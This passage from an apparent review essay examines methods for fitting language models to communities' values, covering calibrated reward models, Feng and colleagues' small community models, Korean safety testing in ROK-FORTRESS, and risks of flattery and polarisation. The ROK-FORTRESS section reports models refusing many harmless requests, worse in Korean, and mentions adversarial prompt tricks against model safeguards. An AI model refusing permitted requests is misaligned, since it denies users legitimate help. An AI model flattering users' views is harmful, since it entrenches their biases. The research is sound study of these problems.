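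They also consider whether a calibrated set would have to include extreme views, and prove that a developer can remove outliers with some loss of accuracy. But a reward model counts as an outlier only if it disagrees with people at least twice as often as the best possible single reward model does. In MultiPref, one of the test datasets, the average majority is 63%, so even the best single reward model disagrees with a random rater about 37% of the time. A reward model could therefore disagree with people almost 74% of the time there without counting as an outlier.

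### Small models that advise a large one

Feng and colleagues trained a separate model for each community, using six copies of Mistral-7B, a small public model, and American news and Reddit posts from the left, centre and right. When a user asks a question, each *community model* writes a comment, and a larger model uses the comments in one of three ways. It can summarise them all to cover the range of views. It can answer from one perspective by choosing the comment that fits it best and basing the answer on that. It can also match a population by estimating how likely each answer is given each comment, then averaging the results, weighted by community size.

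The larger model needs no further training, so the method can work with a commercial model whose parameters are secret. A developer can also add a model for another community later. When Feng and colleagues added a model trained on texts about African cultures, the system's answers moved 6.7% closer to survey answers from Nigeria and Kenya, without moving further from those of other countries.

The comments helped the models of the time. ChatGPT's answers covered 19.3% of the values relevant to a situation without the comments and 29.0% with them. When human judges compared the system's answers with those of ChatGPT prompted for diverse views, they preferred the system's 62.9% of the time and ChatGPT's 17.1% of the time. On OpinionQA, the comments raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 53.1% to 56.4%.

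Kim and colleagues got the opposite result with newer models. The table shows how often each method led a model to pick a group's most common answer.

| Model | Group named in the prompt | Numerical value profile | Community models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 56.6% | 59.1% | 39.3% |
| Phi-4 | 51.2% | 55.7% | 43.2% |
| GLM-4-32B | 56.8% | 59.1% | 47.7% |

Using the community models lowered accuracy by 8 to 17 points compared with simply naming the group. This may be because the newer large models already had more information about these groups than community models trained on political news and Reddit could provide. A community model's weaker output can then replace a better answer. If so, community models will be most useful for groups about which large models have little information.

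Even a good community model can't guarantee that the community's view will reach the user. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the larger model's final summary reflected only about half of the community models' comments, and about a third of its sentences contained material that none of the community models had supplied. Feng and colleagues also warn that hateful communities could train their own models, and say that anyone who uses the system should check for this.

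### National models and safety

Developers in several countries now build models for their own language and culture. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from South Korea that such models do not share a national approach to safety, which suggests that a buyer cannot judge one by its country of origin. They gave 14 models, including four Korean ones, 1,235 harmful requests about subjects such as weapons, terrorism and fraud, each paired with a similar harmless one. A risk score from 0 to 100 measured how much harmful content the answers contained, with more weight for more dangerous details.

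Solar Open, from the Korean company Upstage, had a low risk score but refused about 19% of the harmless requests, more than any other model in the study. The other three Korean models, HyperCLOVA X, Kanana 2 and K-EXAONE, rarely refused harmless requests but had above-average risk scores. These results, from the appendix of Lee and colleagues' paper, don't support their conclusion that Korean models consistently balance safety and usefulness well.

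The ranking is uncertain because experts had refined the harmful prompts against American models, and some of the tricks may work differently on Korean ones. HyperCLOVA X was also one of the three models that graded the answers. Four companies built the Korean models separately and at very different sizes, so the study can't show how fitting a given model to Korean users would change its safety. It does show that models for the same national audience can make opposite mistakes.

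The study also varied the language and the setting of each request. Across all the models, risk scores were about 10 points lower in Korean than in English, and about 4 points lower when Korean institutions and places replaced American ones. Some of the language difference arose because the tricks in the prompts worked less well in translation. When Lee and colleagues removed the tricks, compliance in Korean was still 4.5 points lower on average for models from the closed American developers, but 6 points higher for five openly available models. Refusals of harmless requests also rose in Korean, and roughly doubled in the worst cases. A single global model can therefore treat communities differently even if nobody intended it.

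### Polarisation, flattery and isolation

Critics worry more about how fitted models affect users than about how well the models match them. A conservative who talks only to a conservative model may become more extreme or lose touch with people who disagree. Halpern and colleagues prefer a few shared reward models to one for each person, because full personalisation could create echo chambers and reinforce people's biases.

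The studies of fitting methods measure how well a model predicts or expresses a group's views, but not how using it for months affects people. In Leibo and colleagues' example, a friend rather than a chatbot influenced the man who came to mean his racist memes.

A better reason to expect flattery is that ratings record whether someone liked an answer, and people often like answers that agree with them. In ordinary RLHF, disagreement among raters gives some protection, since an answer that flatters a socialist may annoy a libertarian. Fitting a model to the ratings of one person or a like-minded group removes that protection. The survey by Stray and colleagues suggests that users would not notice, because people found a one-sided argument for their own position about as fair as a balanced answer.

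Supporters of fitted models can reply that a single default model shapes opinion too. In an experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues, ordinary chatbots moved people towards Joe Biden. A default used by hundreds of millions of people could have a much larger total effect than a model built for one congregation.

A default model and models fitted to particular communities can do different kinds of damage. Suppose two equally large groups have average positions of 30 and 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. A default that moves everyone up by 2 points leaves the groups at 32 and 72. They are still 40 points apart, but the whole population has shifted, which could decide a close election. Fitted models that instead push each group 2 points away from the other leave them at 28 and 72, so the average stays the same but the gap grows to 44. Someone who worries mainly about concentrated power will fear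 the overall shift more than the wider gap.

To compare the two effects directly, researchers could randomly assign people to a default model, a model fitted to their views or no model, then measure their opinions, their attitude to opponents and their contact with other people at the start and again several months later. They would also need to check whether the fitted model gave less accurate answers when the facts were unwelcome.

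### Ability and cost

Whether a fitted model keeps its general ability depends largely on the method. Prompts and profiles don't change the parameters, so the model keeps its original abilities, although a poorly chosen instruction can still make an answer worse. Community models also leave the large model unchanged, but a community that used its small model alone would get the ability of a seven-billion-parameter model. Feng and colleagues used six tasks that all concern values and opinions, so their results don't show how the system would handle programming or medical questions.

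Further training is riskier. It did little damage in most of Ali and colleagues' tests, but it left one of Jo's models unable to finish a joke. A developer who trains a separate assistant for each reward model would have to test every assistant for such damage.

These methods place demands on different people. A prompt takes almost no effort or computation. Value profiles require users to spend time rating answers and to reveal something about themselves. With a calibrated set of eight reward models, the company has to train and store eight assistants, and run all eight whenever a user wants to see the full range of answers.

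Community models add to the computation needed to answer each question. Feng and colleagues argue that this addition is minor compared with a commercial model with hundreds of billions of parameters. But their six community models have about 42 billion parameters in total, more than three times as many as Llama 2 13B, one of the models they supplemented.

Someone also has to collect the texts used to train a community model, which favours large communities. If a model cost $50,000 to build, a church with a million members would pay five cents per member, while a language community of a thousand would pay $50 per person. Communities that write little online would have less text to use even if they could find the money. The original six advisers, trained mostly on American sources, brought the system's answers 25.8% closer to public opinion in the United States but only 9.3% closer in Nigeria.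 A company that fits models only to communities that can pay, or that have already published plenty of text, will give the least help to the people its default model serves worst.
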